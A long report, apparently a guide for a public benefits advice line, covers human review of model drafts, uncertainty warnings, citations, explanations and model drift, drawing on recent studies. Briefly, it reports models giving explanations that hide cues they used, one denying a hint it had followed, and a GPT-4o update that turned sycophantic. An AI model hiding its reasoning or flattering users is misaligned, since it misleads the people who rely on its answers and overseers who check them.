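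For the advice line, this is an argument against reviewing the high-confidence answers as well as the drafts below the threshold. Caseworkers who caught 80% of those 105 high-confidence errors would remove 84, but if they also changed 2% of the 6,895 right answers to wrong ones, they would add 138. At the same rates, caseworkers reviewing the 3,000 drafts below the threshold, where 23% are wrong, would remove 556 errors and add 46.

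### Designing the review

*Trusting the Tool* cites research finding that asking reviewers to decide before they see the model's answer reduces over-reliance. This is only a partial remedy, because the physicians in the CORA study did it and still often deferred to the model. It also takes longer, because the caseworker can no longer start from the draft. As a compromise, caseworkers could write down only the key point, such as the amount or whether the caller qualifies, before the software shows the draft. If this halved the miss rate from 20% to 10%, it would prevent about 70 errors a month, which would justify spending up to £2.30 more on each of the 3,000 reviews.

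Correcting a draft should take no more effort than approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when doing so took extra work. A caseworker who can approve a draft with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it has the same incentive to leave errors uncorrected. The screen should also show the full current rule beside the draft, because a short quotation chosen by the model may leave out the exception that makes the answer wrong.

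Workload limits how carefully anyone can check. The 3,000 handed-over drafts and the 429 answers flagged by the claim check add up to 3,429 reviews a month, or about 34 per working day for each of five caseworkers. Frequent false alarms can lead people to disregard warnings, so a checker whose flags are right only 2% of the time may make reviewers less careful with useful flags. If the queue grows, the agency should add staff or let callers wait rather than shorten each review without measuring the effect.

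The agency can measure the miss rate by mixing drafts with known errors into the queue, as long as none of them can reach a caller. If caseworkers miss 20 of 100 such drafts, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from 13% to 29%, or about 90 to 200 of the 695 errors each month. The planted errors should be copies of real ones, since obvious mistakes would make the reviewers look better than they are.

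The table below combines the automatic checks with human review, assuming that reviewers are equally good at reviewing every draft and never change a right answer to a wrong one.

| Arrangement | Errors in unreviewed answers | Errors missed in review | Total | Share of 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers miss 20%, no automatic check | 105 | 139 | 244 | 2.4% |
| Claim check added | 21 | 156 | 177 | 1.8% |
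| Second model also added, with overlapping misses | 15 | 157 | 172 | 1.7% |
| Claim check only, reviewers miss 10% | 21 | 78 | 99 | 1.0% |

The claim check brings the service back under its 2% target. With that check in place, adding the second model prevents only about five more errors a month, while halving the reviewers' miss rate prevents 78. An agency in this position should spend any additional money on better review rather than another model.

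## Telling users how sure the system is

Even with the claim check and the caseworkers' reviews, about 177 wrong answers a month reach the advice line's callers. The agency could warn callers that an answer may be wrong, so that some check it before acting. Researchers have tried many forms of warning, from a fixed notice to red shading on single words. A warning is useful only if it leads people to reject more wrong answers without rejecting too many right ones.

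### Measuring what people accept

The agency needs to know how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Suppose two groups of volunteers read the same 1,000 answers from the bare model, 920 of them right, and only the second group sees a warning:

| | No warning | Warning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 920 | 828 (90%) | 690 (75%) | −138 |
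| Wrong answers accepted, out of 80 | 56 (70%) | 36 (45%) | −20 |

The warning helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, since the acceptance rate fell further for wrong answers. But there are more than 11 right answers for every wrong one, so the warning stopped people from accepting about seven right answers for each wrong one. The share of errors among the accepted answers fell only from 6.3% to 5.0%.

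Whether the warning is worthwhile depends on what people do after they reject an answer. If all 158 ask a caseworker, at £4 each, the agency pays £632 to prevent 20 errors that would have cost £2,000. If the 138 who rejected a correct answer instead give up a claim and lose £100 each, the warning costs them £13,800.

The balance improves if the warning appears only where errors are common. In the advice line's lowest confidence band, about 40 answers in 100 are wrong. If acceptance fell by the same amounts as before, warnings on 100 of those answers would stop users from accepting ten wrong answers and nine correct ones.

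Neither a trust questionnaire nor a count of how often people follow the system can supply these figures. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites reviews that warn against treating people's dependence on a system as evidence of its trustworthiness. *I’m Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) shows how far attitudes and behaviour can diverge. In its experiment with 404 people, first-person expressions of doubt lowered agreement with the system's answers by six percentage points, while ratings of its trustworthiness stayed at about 3.9 out of 5. People also said they had used the linked sources for 64 to 72% of the answers, but they had opened a link for only 31 to 35%.

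Agreement is an imperfect measure too, because people may reach the same answer on their own. In that experiment, people who never saw the system's answers still gave the same ones 58% of the time. Testers should report the right answers people reject as well as the errors they accept. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) points out that researchers have studied under-reliance less, although it can do as much harm.

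The advice line's conversation logs rarely record what a caller did afterwards, so the agency would have to run its own test with volunteers. It would need about 60 independent judgements of wrong answers for each version of the warning to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance of those answers from 70% to 45%. At the model's error rate of 8%, that would take 750 answers per version, so testers usually add extra wrong answers. They then have to weight the results by the real error rate, and this weighting can reverse the conclusion.

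### Disclaimers and hedges

The easiest warning to add is a fixed notice under every answer, like ChatGPT's reminder that it can make mistakes. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared such a notice with more specialised methods on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Only the notice significantly improved people's reliance overall, by reducing both over-reliance and under-reliance. No method clearly worked on a second task, which measured how far people moved towards the model's advice.

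A notice that never changes contains no information about which answers are wrong. If it helped on the LSAT questions, that was perhaps because it made people think the problems through themselves. That wouldn't help a caller who doesn't know the earnings limit, because the limit can't be worked out by reasoning.

Hedges are phrases in an answer that express doubt. Kim and colleagues tested them with eight yes-or-no medical questions. The answers were based on those of Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and half were wrong. Participants could also search the internet. In two of the four groups, half of the answers, chosen at random, opened with a hedge.

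| What the group saw | Agreed with the system | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but...") | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges ("It's not clear, but...") | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No system | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure", made a significant difference compared with plain answers. This is weak evidence for preferring them to hedges like "It's not clear", because the groups that saw the two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system.

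Hedges improved overall accuracy largely because half of the answers were wrong. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered people's accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2% when the system was right and raised it from 43.6% to 52.0% when the system was wrong. If the system were right 92% of the time, the same rates would give an overall accuracy of 88.3% without a hedge and 86.2% with one. At these rates, a hedge improves accuracy only for answers with more than about a 26% chance of being wrong. That includes answers in the advice line's lowest confidence band but not those in the middle band, where 15% are wrong. These estimates are rough because people would probably treat a more accurate system differently.

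The phrase that introduces an answer can greatly affect whether people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured this effect in a simulated trivia task. People relied on the answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% after "I'm completely sure it's". The 16-point gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could be chance, because all the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. The gap between 4% and 92% is too large for that. A phrase that makes nearly everyone reject an answer expresses too much doubt for one that has a 60% chance of being right.

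There is less evidence that hedges lead people to check sources. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park, 2025), a pilot study with only six participants, found that checking rose from 30% to 70% of answers after "I'm not sure". Kim and colleagues found no significant difference in link use between their groups.

### Matching the words to the model's confidence

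Hedges should be more useful when they mark the answers the model is least sure of. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, first measured how much of a model's uncertainty its ordinary explanations convey. Across two experiments, 301 people estimated the probability that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o were right. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from token probabilities, which the participants did not see.

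The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. They also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

Longer explanations raised people's confidence in the answers but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is A", a difference too small to show that the short form is better. An agency that wants careful readers therefore has a reason to cut explanations that only make an answer look thorough.

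In the second experiment, the researchers varied the wording between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure". They then selected the judgements in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. There, people's estimates were more accurate and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This selection simulates a service that matches its wording to the model's confidence, so a live trial might turn out differently.

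Matched wording helped participants judge the model's answers, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They could recognise a doubtful answer but did not know enough to correct it. When they overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. A caller who distrusts an answer is in the same position unless the service gives her an easy way to reach someone who knows the rules.

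### Labels, percentages and source icons

A service can also show its confidence beside the answer instead of in the text. In the largest of these experiments, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults one screenshot each of a chatbot answering a question. The question concerned plant care, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and the answer was either right or wrong. Below it, participants saw one of the following, or nothing:

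- a label giving high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent chat bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- source icons
- source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence

The researchers assigned high or low confidence to answers regardless of whether they were right. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and of low-confidence answers at 3.62. The same participants also rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong ones at 3.62. The arbitrary confidence signal and the correctness of the answer therefore had about the same small effect on people's judgement.

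Users initially trusted the system most when it showed plain labels, less when it showed source icons, and least when it showed percentages. Trust was only about 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations higher with labels or icons than with percentages. In interviews for the same study, most of the eight participants had said they preferred percentages, so asking users what they like is a poor substitute for a test. The source icons appeared with both right and wrong answers, so any trust they added did not show that users were judging the answers better.

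After participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust. Indicators could still be useful, because people need an estimate only before they find out. The bigger problems are that the effects were small even beforehand, often no different from showing no indicator, and that participants gave their impressions of a screenshot without having to decide whether to act on the answer.

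The experiment did find that wrong answers reduced trust more when they came with a high-confidence signal. Trust rose when people learned that an answer was right and fell much further when they learned that it was wrong. On average, it fell by 0.57 points among those who had seen a high-confidence signal and by 0.41 among those who had seen a low-confidence one.

### Marking doubtful steps and words

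A caller who gets one figure for a whole answer can't tell whether to doubt the deadline or the earnings limit. But Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) found in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* that giving more detail can backfire. They divided 192 people into four groups of 48 and gave everyone the same model's answers to eight medical questions. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

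| Uncertainty display | Agreed with the model | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Bar for the whole answer | 65.7% | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Diagram with a figure for each reasoning step | 66.9% | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Red shading on uncertain words | 73.0% | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Shading individual words was the only display that significantly changed how often people agreed with the answers. It raised agreement by about six percentage points for both right and wrong answers, though the increase for wrong answers was 11 points in a second set of estimates in the paper. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that marking individual words gives "local reassurance". If so, the many unshaded words may have made the rest of the answer look safe. The shading was based on token probabilities,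 so a common false statement might have no red in it.

The diagram of reasoning steps did not change agreement, but people who saw it opened links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without a display, and searched the web less. They may have treated the diagram itself as a check. None of the displays significantly improved accuracy.

The four groups' displays differed in appearance and in the method used to estimate uncertainty, as well as in level of detail, so the results apply to these particular designs. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* found that highlighting had the opposite effect. On the LSAT questions, it made people significantly better at resisting bad advice, but they also tended to use less of the good advice, and their reliance did not improve significantly overall.

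### Leaving doubtful content out

All these displays leave the doubtful content on the screen. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) tested the effect of removing it. In the study, 148 IBM employees each read four biographies written by ChatGPT and judged a statement about each person. On average, 43% of the claims in the biographies were false.

| Treatment of the false content | Belief in the system's trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Statements judged correctly |
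|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 3.22 | 78% |
| Highlighted | 3.23 | 66% |
| Left as it was, with the true content highlighted | 3.31 | 78% |
| Removed, with "[..]" in its place | 3.87 | 86% |
| Replaced with something vaguer but true | 3.87 | 90% |

Removing the false content or making it vaguer produced significantly more trust than any of the other three treatments. Both also led to significantly better judgements than highlighting the false content, but not significantly better than leaving the text unchanged.

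In this experiment the extra trust was deserved, because human annotators had identified the false facts and the edited text was more accurate. An automatic filter would remove some true claims and keep some false ones, and the reader would have no sign of either mistake. Do and Geyer acknowledge this limit and say that their findings do not apply to flawed systems or to high-stakes decisions that need human oversight.

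There is a good moral argument for leaving out doubtful information. The philosopher Paul Grice held that people who cooperate in conversation don't say what they believe to be false or lack evidence for. If the advice line shows a doubtful earnings limit with a warning, the caller has to judge whether to trust it, and she has no means of doing so. She may also remember the amount and forget the warning.

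The argument against omission is that it makes a decision for the caller without telling her. If the filter deleted a true exception, she could lose money, while the same deletion made the service appear more reliable and raised its trust score.

The service can avoid most of this conflict by making the gap visible. It can withhold the doubtful amount, say that it could not confirm it, and pass the question to a caseworker. Do and Geyer's removal version also marked its gaps, so its good results are not evidence for silent deletion. Their vaguer version gave no such sign. On an advice line, "you can earn a limited amount" would be true, but a caller couldn't use it to decide whether to take on more hours. Do and Geyer also suggest hiding doubtful content until the user moves the mouse over it. That would suit a caseworker better than a caller, because the caseworker can check what appears.

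### Why the experiments disagree

The signals in these experiments differed greatly in quality, and so did what the researchers measured:

| Experiment | Basis of the signal | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Placed at random | Answered medical questions |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Matched afterwards to the model's token probabilities | Estimated the chance that an answer was right |
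| Villavicencio and colleagues | The model's own figures and token probabilities, not checked for calibration | Answered medical questions |
| Warren and colleagues | Assigned without regard to correctness | Rated one screenshot |
| Do and Geyer | Human fact-checking | Judged statements about a biography |

Judgement improved most clearly in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues and by Do and Geyer, where the signal was informative. A random hedge can only make people more cautious in general, which helps if the system is often wrong. Kim and Warren and their colleagues might have found larger benefits with informative signals. This is also why the agency should correct its confidence figures against graded answers before showing them to anyone.

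People also disagree about what "confidence" means. Some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had double-checked the answer. Several switched between meanings within one interview. A user who reads "85% confident" as "we have checked this" will be less careful than one who reads it as a 15% chance of error.

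The stakes matter too, since people in the screenshot experiment rated medical answers as less accurate than the others whichever indicator they saw. Many participants in the study by Villavicencio and colleagues already knew that models make things up and checked answers even without an uncertainty display, so a warning could add less. Most participants in that study had university degrees, so they may not resemble the advice line's callers.

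Expertise should help people act on a warning, but their own view of their expertise is a poor guide to how well they judge a model's answers. Steyvers and colleagues found no evidence that participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic judged the answers better than other participants did.

### Choosing a display for the advice line

The evidence suggests that the agency should not count on callers to catch errors. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who saw the better kind of hedge still did slightly worse than people without the system. The agency should therefore meet its 2% target without relying on warnings, and treat any errors callers catch as a bonus.

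The case against a general warning on an already accurate service is fairly strong. Suppose the falls in acceptance from the first example applied to the 6,571 answers a month that pass the claim check and go straight to callers. A warning on all of them would prevent about five errors and lead callers to reject about 980 right answers. If all those callers contacted a caseworker, the agency would spend nearly £4,000 to prevent about £500 of harm. The agency may still need a small fixed notice for honesty or legal reasons, but it shouldn't expect much protection from it.

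The evidence for putting warnings on selected answers is moderate. It comes from the simulated matching by Steyvers and colleagues and from arithmetic that assumes callers would behave like participants in experiments. The confidence figures must also be accurate enough to identify the risky answers. The advice line already sends its less certain answers to caseworkers, so it would have few left to mark with a warning.

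A reassuring label needs the same scrutiny as a warning. If the agency added "checked by a caseworker" to reviewed answers, it would raise trust in the less reliable answers. With the claim check in place and reviewers who miss 20% of errors, 4.5% of reviewed answers are wrong, compared with 0.3% of those that go straight to callers.

The evidence on format is weaker. Shading single words is a poor choice for callers. In one experiment it made people more likely to accept wrong answers, and in another it also tended to reduce their use of good advice. Plain words seem better than a bare percentage, mainly because people interpret percentages in so many ways. If the agency shows a number, it can explain what was counted, for example "In our tests, 96 of 100 answers like this were right."

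When a detail is in doubt, a message that names it is probably better than a general expression of doubt. The service could write, "We could not confirm the deadline for this form. A caseworker will check it and reply by Thursday." None of these experiments tested a message like this, so the agency should try it on volunteers, using both right and wrong answers, before it goes live.

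## Giving users sources and explanations they can check

A warning can make a caller doubt an answer, but it doesn't help her find out whether the answer is right. For that she needs evidence, and services built on language models display three things that look like it:

- A source is a text that exists independently of the answer, such as a benefit rule. The service links to it or quotes it.
- A written explanation is the model's account of why its answer is right, such as "You qualify because you earn less than the limit."
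- A reasoning trace is the text that some models write while working on a question. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary instead of the trace itself.

A caller who has the source can read the rule and compare it with the answer, without trusting the model. Explanations and traces come from the same model as the answer, so if the model has the earnings limit wrong, its explanation will probably contain the same wrong limit. The caller may be able to redo a sum or spot a contradiction in the explanation, but she needs a source to confirm its figures.

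### Why an explanation may not show how the model reached its answer

An explanation can give good reasons for an answer without describing how the model produced it, as Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) stress in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. Many, especially those who knew little about language models, took its step-by-step answers or citations as descriptions of how it had produced its answers.

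A model writes an explanation the same way it writes an answer, by predicting one token after another, so the explanation need not match the calculations behind the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that asking for an explanation can change the answer, and that a model's tendency to please its user can lead it to give a coherent but misleading explanation.

Researchers can test whether a model's explanation reflects what influenced its answer by planting a hint in the question and checking whether the explanation mentions it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reviews studies in which models followed cues they never mentioned, including cases where a model denied seeing a hint it had used. Sarfati and colleagues also found that removing a news article shifted a forecast but left the written reasoning unchanged.

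*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations often helped an observer predict its behaviour. It tested 18 models, including the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. A model's own explanations helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger models, which suggests that a model has some information about itself that others lack. An explanation may therefore reflect a model's usual criteria and still leave out what decided a particular answer.

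The agency can test explanations without access to the model's internals. If the service's explanation is that a caller qualifies because she has a child, staff can remove the child from the question, ask the new version several times and see whether the answer changes. This may help them trace an error, but it would not show the caller that the answer she received is right, since an explanation could accurately describe how the model applied a repealed rule.

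### How often citations support their claims

Most citations in current systems lead to real pages on the right topic, but many of those pages don't support the claim.

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten models and research agents, mostly from 2025 or earlier. Between 5 and 18% of the links were dead. They counted a dead link as made up if the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, had no copy of it. Between 3 and 13% of all links counted as made up, though some of these may have led to real pages that the archive had missed.

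*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that only 1 to 2% of links were made up, a lower rate than in the earlier study. It used conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, as well as tests run through the providers' APIs. The rate may be lower because the models were newer or because everyday questions are easier than the earlier study's research tasks. Dead links are also easy to remove. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links, fewer than 1% of the links in their final answers were dead.

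A harder test is whether the cited page supports the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write cited reports on 130 research questions. Software paired each sentence with its citation and fetched the page. A language model then judged whether the page was on the topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The table shows the results for six of the models.

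| Model | Links that worked | Pages on the topic | Claims supported by the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 made claims that were less well supported than those of older models from the same companies, so an upgrade can make citations worse. Support also fell when the models were allowed to search more. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

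These figures may be too harsh. The judge failed any claim whose support was uncertain, and the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, though the model may not have intended this.

Amani and colleagues instead measured how many of all claims were supported by the citation directly after them, and found that between 30 and 46% were. The rest included claims with no citation and claims supported elsewhere in the answer's sources. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14 to 53% of claims were supported only by pages that the model had found but not cited. At least 15 to 20% of claims had no support in any page from the search, and these were also less accurate. The automated judge agreed with human annotators 93% of the time.

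Journalists who assessed AI assistants' answers about the news for the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC also found frequent problems. According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 31% of answers had major sourcing problems (missing, misleading or incorrect attributions). Gemini did worst, with significant issues of some kind in 76% of its answers (EBU, 2025).

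A citation can also support a weaker claim than the one in the answer. For example, the source might say that a rule covers most claimants, while the answer says it covers everyone. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) measured such overstatement in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. For each conclusion in a report, one software agent searched the cited documents for support and another for qualifications and contrary findings. A language model then scored how far the conclusion went beyond this evidence.

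On each of the four sets of questions, at least 22% of the conclusions from each of the seven systems were materially too strong. That share is uncertain, because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's flags for materially too strong conclusions.

One likely cause is that models don't open most of the documents they cite. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of them and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. When the researchers supplied the full documents and told the models to match their claims to the evidence, overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Doing only one of these helped much less. The advice line can easily do both, because the agency already has the full text of its rules.

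### How sources and explanations affect users

Kim and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 308 people answered eight difficult factual questions with help from an invented assistant. Half of the assistant's answers were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
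| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people accept more of both right and wrong answers, while sources helped them tell the two apart. Without explanations or sources, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the protection they gave against wrong answers, but it also led people to accept more right ones. If the assistant were right 92% of the time, like the advice line's model, people would end up with the right answer for about 75% of questions with sources and an explanation, and 70% with sources alone. But 100 answers would cost about £700 with both and £650 with sources alone, if each accepted error costs £100 and each rejected answer leads to a £4 call to a caseworker. That difference is small, so the agency should test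 both versions on its own questions.

People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contain contradictions. One affirmed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. With only three such explanations, other differences between the questions may account for part of the gap. Still, a service that polishes an explanation without resolving its contradiction removes a useful clue.

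Callers often can't work out a benefits rule for themselves. To simulate this, Palod and colleagues tested five groups of 25 high-school graduates on problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that most of them could not solve. In May 2026 they reported how often each group accepted a model's answers, half of which were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
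|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Explanation in favour of the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

The paper's results only weakly support the conclusion in its abstract that traces and one-sided explanations make people accept answers whether or not they are right. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points, and traces did not raise it at all. The paper defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and this share was highest in the group given no explanation.

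Showing arguments for and against the answer had the best results, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. With so few, a seven-point difference between groups could easily be due to chance. The idea is still worth trying with caseworkers, who can look up the disputed point.

People in the study rated 83% of the one-sided explanations as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model had written those explanations after the answer existed. They rated 56.5% of the traces as helpful for this purpose.

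A friendly style can also make false answers more convincing. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar (2026) gave 477 people false health information from a chatbot. People found the more conversational version more credible, even when it claimed that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

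Liao and Sundar also compared a warning icon, an optional button for checking the answer, a compulsory button and no verification tool. The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of the participants who were given the optional button used it, but they may have been more sceptical from the start. Because the information was false, the experiment can't show whether checking also helps people accept right answers.

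### Whether people check

Outside such experiments, people rarely open links. According to PPC Land, the Pew Research Center tracked 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a link inside Google's AI summaries in 1% of visits. PPC Land also reported that Google called the method flawed and the searches unrepresentative.

Surveys suggest that people who use chatbots for news click through to sources more often. In a Reuters Institute survey of 27 markets, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click from chatbots to original sources, according to The Decoder. Press Gazette reports that only about 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, so the share among those users could be as high as 40%. But people may overstate how often they click, since participants in the 2024 experiment on hedges reported using sources about twice as often as they opened them. In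 the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, even though they had a task to complete.

The mere presence of a source raises trust. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed AI search results to a representative sample of American adults, as part of an experiment with 4,927 people. Reference links increased trust just as much when they were broken or made up as when they were valid.

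Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found a similar but weaker effect in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. They had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and added zero, one or five citations to its answers. Random citations, taken from other people's questions, also raised trust, but less than relevant ones did. People hovered over a citation to check it for only 9.8% of the cited answers.

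These results don't contradict the benefit that Kim and colleagues found, because all the sources in their study were real and relevant. Readers can trust a bad citation without opening it, so a service should show a citation only after checking that the source supports the claim.

The service can also make checking easier. ChatGPT and NotebookLM link statements to documents in a side panel, but the reader still has to judge whether the document supports the statement, as *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) points out. *PaperTrail* (2026) presents an interface that splits an answer into separate claims and shows the matching evidence for each. For the advice line, this suggests three rules:

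- Show the relevant passage directly below the claim, so the caller doesn't have to open a document and search it.
- Give each claim its own source, so she knows which words to compare.
- Keep the passage short, but include any exception and the date from which the rule applies.

The main argument for these rules is that they save effort. None of the experiments above compared a link with a passage shown in place. In the study by Ding and colleagues, people were more likely to check when they saw five citations than when they saw one, but those citations covered a whole answer rather than separate claims.

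### A benefits answer with three citations

Suppose a caller asks whether she can take a part-time job and keep her allowance. The service replies that she can earn up to £150 a week, that her partner's earnings don't count, and that she has 30 days to return the form. All three citations lead to real rules about the right benefit:

| Claim | Cited passage | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| She can earn up to £150 a week | "The full allowance is payable on earnings of up to £150 a week." | Supports the claim |
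| Her partner's earnings don't count | "Claimants must report a partner who moves into the household." | Real, but doesn't cover earnings |
| She has 30 days to return the form | "The form must arrive within 14 days of the date of the letter." | Contradicts the claim |

In a poor design, the caller sees a fluent paragraph with three footnote numbers and a list of document titles at the end. Each link opens the first page of an 80-page rulebook. The answer would score 100% for both working links and relevant pages, although the sources support only one claim in three. If the caller trusts the links and returns the form on day 20, she will miss the deadline.

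In a good design, she sees each claim with its passage directly below it. The conflict between 30 and 14 days is then obvious. The problem with her partner's earnings is harder to notice, because she has to realise that something is missing from the passage. The service should therefore compare each claim with its passage itself before it sends the answer.

If the service's automatic claim check works, the caller never sees the two bad claims. She sees the earnings limit with its source passage, the deadline quoted from the rule, and a message such as "We could not confirm whether your partner's earnings count. A caseworker will check this before you decide." Until the caseworker replies, the service should not tell her that she can take the job, because the missing rule could change the answer.

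The passages mainly protect against errors that the check misses, and they may not prevent many. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people opened a source for a quarter of the wrong answers, and those who did gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. If callers did the same, links would prevent about six of the 177 errors that reach them each month. If half the callers checked and every check exposed the error, links would prevent 88.

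The agency can find out where its own service falls in that range by showing volunteers answers like this one, some with links to the sources and some with the source passages included in the answer. Some of the answers should be fully correct, as in a test of warnings.

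## Detecting changes in the model after launch

The advice line's model got 92% of the test questions right in the weeks when the agency tested it. That figure can go out of date without anyone at the agency changing anything. Engineers call a change over time in a service's answers drift, and it has several causes:

- The provider updates the model, or retires it and offers a newer one.
- The provider changes a setting, its standing instructions, or the hardware and software that run the model.
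- Some requests go to a different model, by design or by mistake.
- Callers ask about new things, such as a benefit that started last month, and an unchanged model answers those questions less well.

A provider can change a model without changing its name. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT, while its coding tool Codex kept the July version under the same name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which reports the safety tests, distinguishes the two versions by month. OpenAI had also updated the model that the new version replaced in ChatGPT, once in May and again in June.

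### Faults that providers have described

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o in ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday the company could see a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

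OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the few users who tried the update in advance had liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but no pre-release test measured sycophancy, and the company released the update because of the users' reactions. Those reactions were a poor guide because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. OpenAI thinks that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed to the sycophancy.

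Anthropic's models got worse in August 2025 because of three faults in the systems that ran them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that one fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4, at first 0.8%, to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change in how the company spread requests across servers then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. On Amazon's cloud service, which also sells access to Claude, the share peaked at 0.18%.

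The other two faults affected how the model chose tokens, and one of them sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic's tests missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The first fault began on 5 August, and the company deployed a fix on 4 September.

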